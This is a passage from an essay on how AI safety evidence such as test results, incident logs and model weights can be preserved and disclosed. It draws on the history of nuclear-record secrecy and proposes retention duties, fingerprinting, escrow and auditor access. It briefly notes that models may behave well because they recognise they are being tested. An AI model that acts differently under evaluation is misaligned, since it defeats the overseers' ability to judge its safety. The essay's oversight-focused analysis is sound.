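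### Lawsuits and subpoenas

Someone with a legal claim can demand company records that the public can't. In the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected that this violated users' privacy. The general duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

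Courts can also punish the destruction of records. American litigants must preserve relevant records once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a party deletes electronic records to keep them from its opponent, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to that party. The agencies that lost radiation records faced no such general presumption.

A lawsuit gives access only to records relevant to a particular claim, and it needs a plaintiff who knows enough to bring that claim. Judges usually let companies mark sensitive papers confidential, so the lawyers and their experts may read them but other researchers can't. Many cases also settle before trial. Copyright suits are also poorly suited to finding out whether a model is dangerous.

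A congressional committee has wider powers. It can subpoena a private company without proving that anyone has been injured, and it can publish what it receives. Mowshowitz urges Congress to do this with the full METR report, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. However, publishing evidence does not oblige anyone to act on it, as Markey's subcommittee found in 1986.

### Running the hazard again

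Nobody can repeat the Green Run, but a reviewer with a model's weights can run the model again and observe it. This could overcome the problem the AEC's statisticians had, which was too few reactor-years of data. Suppose a reviewer puts a stored model in the same tempting situation 300,000 times, which a computer could do in days, and it never misbehaves. By the rule of three, which also gives the statisticians' ceiling of 1 in 500, the model's rate of misbehaviour in that situation is below 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000, with 95 percent confidence.

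A reviewer who reruns a model in a recreated situation would learn only how it behaves in that situation, and recreating it requires more than the model's weights. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the software it can use and the websites it visits. Services Australia was already repairing its portal by mid-September, so nobody can rerun the June breach against the live site. Models may also behave well because they recognise a test, which Anthropic lists among the reasons evaluators need expertise.

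Rare events are even harder to find by rerunning a model. If a model does something dangerous once in 100 million runs and the reviewer doesn't know what triggers it, a million reruns have only a 1 percent chance of showing it. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching billions of past runs. Reviewers can use a log to find the situation worth repeating, so the weights are much less useful without one.

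Storage is cheap enough that cost should rarely determine whether records are kept. The weights of a model with two trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up four terabytes, which cost roughly $90 a month to store at an ordinary cloud price of about $23 per terabyte. Three billion agent runs averaging a megabyte each would fill three petabytes and cost about $70,000 a month, a small sum for a company that can afford to produce them. Keeping an old model available to customers costs far more because it occupies expensive chips.

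Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases, and of those it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It announced this in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), and its reasons included users' attachment to old models, the models' research value and their possible welfare. Mowshowitz, in *AI #164*, wants the company to keep all its models available permanently. Stored weights would be enough for an official inquiry if someone also kept the software that runs them. But the promise has no legal force, would end with the company and does not cover training logs.

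Deletion is the greater danger. The AEC's typists made carbon copies, which spread through laboratories, contractors' offices and private collections. This scattering delayed searchers by years, but it also saved some papers, such as the Army policy that the Advisory Committee's staff found among a Nobel laureate's files at Yale. A company can keep its training logs in a single storage system and lose them to a routine setting that deletes anything older than 90 days, even if nobody intends to hide anything. If the company also fails to record what it deleted, a reviewer will be unable to tell whether the deletion was routine or meant to conceal something, as happened with the AEC's intelligence files.

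A private owner's secrecy also has no set end date. Most classified U.S. government papers eventually open on a set date unless officials object, but a trade secret stays protected for as long as its owner keeps it secret, and no archive is due to receive the records.

### What eight years would mean for AI

The AEC withheld the WASH-740 update for eight years, about 1.6 times as long as it took to build the Oyster Creek reactor. Jersey Central Power and Light received its construction permit for Oyster Creek in December 1964 and started the plant in 1969.

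AI models succeed one another much faster than reactors did. METR was reviewing a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by late September Anthropic had published a safety report on Opus 5.5. If those seven months count as one generation, the AEC's delay is equivalent to about 11 months in AI development. The 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email were nearly 40 percent of a generation, comparable to about two years of reactor construction.

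At that pace, an eight-year delay would cover about 14 generations. Results that a company withheld at the end of 2018 would be coming out now and would describe systems such as OpenAI's first GPT model, which had 117 million parameters and struggled to write a coherent page. At the doubled rate that METR estimates for Anthropic, the next eight years would bring 16 years of progress at the 2024–25 pace. That extrapolation is crude, but a finding withheld for eight years would clearly arrive too late to affect the model it described, or even that model's successors.

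The evidence might be destroyed before it can be released. A company that redacts a document in December 2026 could lawfully destroy the redacted passages in December 2031, three years before an eight-year delay would end. If the AEC had thrown out Brookhaven's drafts after five years, they would have been gone by 1970, and Myron Cherry would have had nothing to sue for in 1973.

### Duties to preserve and outside custody

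The simplest remedy would be to extend the duty to preserve redacted passages so that it also covers test results, incident logs and weights, even if the company never publishes anything about them. A retention period of ten years, which the EU uses for documentation, would be longer than a delay like the AEC's. The company would also need to keep a list of whatever it destroys. The Clinton administration rejected such a list for federal agencies as impractical, but software can produce one automatically.

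A regulator would have to know that the company had not altered the files. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a method for checking compliance with limits on large training runs. The chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone changes the weights. The company would keep a transcript of the training, and inspectors could rerun parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. If an outsider held similar fingerprints of safety logs, a company could keep the logs secret but could not alter them unnoticed. The outsider could also tell that a file had been deleted, but could not recover it from its fingerprint.

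Storing records outside the company would also protect them from deletion. Software companies already deposit source code with independent agents, who release it to customers if the supplier goes bankrupt. An archive or regulator could hold encrypted safety records in the same way, and a court or inquiry could authorise their release. Model weights are harder to store this way because a second copy gives thieves a second target. It may be safer to leave the weights with the company and forbid it to delete them.

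### Release dates and confidential access

Anthropic's reason for the METR redactions supports setting a fixed release date. The company fears helping competitors catch up, and that concern should fade as they develop similar methods or the methods go out of use. Details of a 2026 training run may be worth little to a rival by 2029. A rule could open such records after two or three years unless the company persuaded a regulator that a particular passage was still sensitive. This would put the burden of proof on whoever wanted secrecy, as the National Academies recommended for nuclear papers in 1995. Three years is still about five generations of models, so a release date would mainly help researchers and people who have been harmed, and would not help a government decide whether to allow the next model.

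Experts with confidential access can review records sooner than if they had to wait for public release. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than type questions into a finished model. They should also be able to examine its weights and internal workings, and read documents about how the company trained and tested it. They could do this on the company's premises or through controlled connections, without taking the files away. Anthropic has chosen to give METR roughly this kind of access. Illinois's audits will be compulsory, but they need only establish whether a company has complied.

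Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditors are enough. She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She argues that nobody yet has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. Without the kind of agreed rules that financial auditors can apply, AI evaluators often have to make judgement calls, which other scientists can't correct unless they see the evidence. The Hanford thyroid study supports this view. Its draft overstated the study's statistical power, and outside statisticians found the error only because they could examine the methods. Private access can provide a prompt warning but is poorly suited to settling scientific disputes.

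### Dangerous knowledge, trade secrets and empty files

Some records would be dangerous to publish. A thorough test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may include answers that would help them do it, and a report on a hacking incident may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed. The security argument against releasing nuclear records also applies here, because a technique that leading developers have abandoned can still be useful to a beginner. These dangers are a good reason to withhold model weights and test answers, but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that a model failed the test, when it failed, or what managers did about it.

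Trade secrets are harder to separate from the evidence of risk, just as Hanford's plutonium output was hard to separate from its contamination records. A detailed account of why Anthropic's research is accelerating would also show competitors how to accelerate theirs. METR found that it could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what the company wanted removed. If spreading that information would speed up a race that already worries the company's leaders, secrecy has a safety benefit. But the company also profits from secrecy, so someone else should judge how much is necessary.

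A duty to keep every conversation would preserve users' medical questions and family quarrels along with the evidence of misuse, as OpenAI complained in the *New York Times* case. The duty could be limited to the company's own tests and internal agents, plus conversations connected with a reported incident, but it would then miss harms that nobody had reported.

Staff who expect outsiders to read their words may write fewer of them down. Partly for this reason, FOIA protects agencies' internal deliberations. An AEC officer wrote in a memorandum that he feared a lawsuit over the plutonium injections. He might have telephoned instead if the patients' families had been likely to read it. Keeping discussions confidential for longer than test results would reduce the temptation to leave things unwritten. The risk is also smaller for records that software makes automatically. Engineers can hardly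 train a model without logs, even if a manager avoids putting doubts about it in an email.
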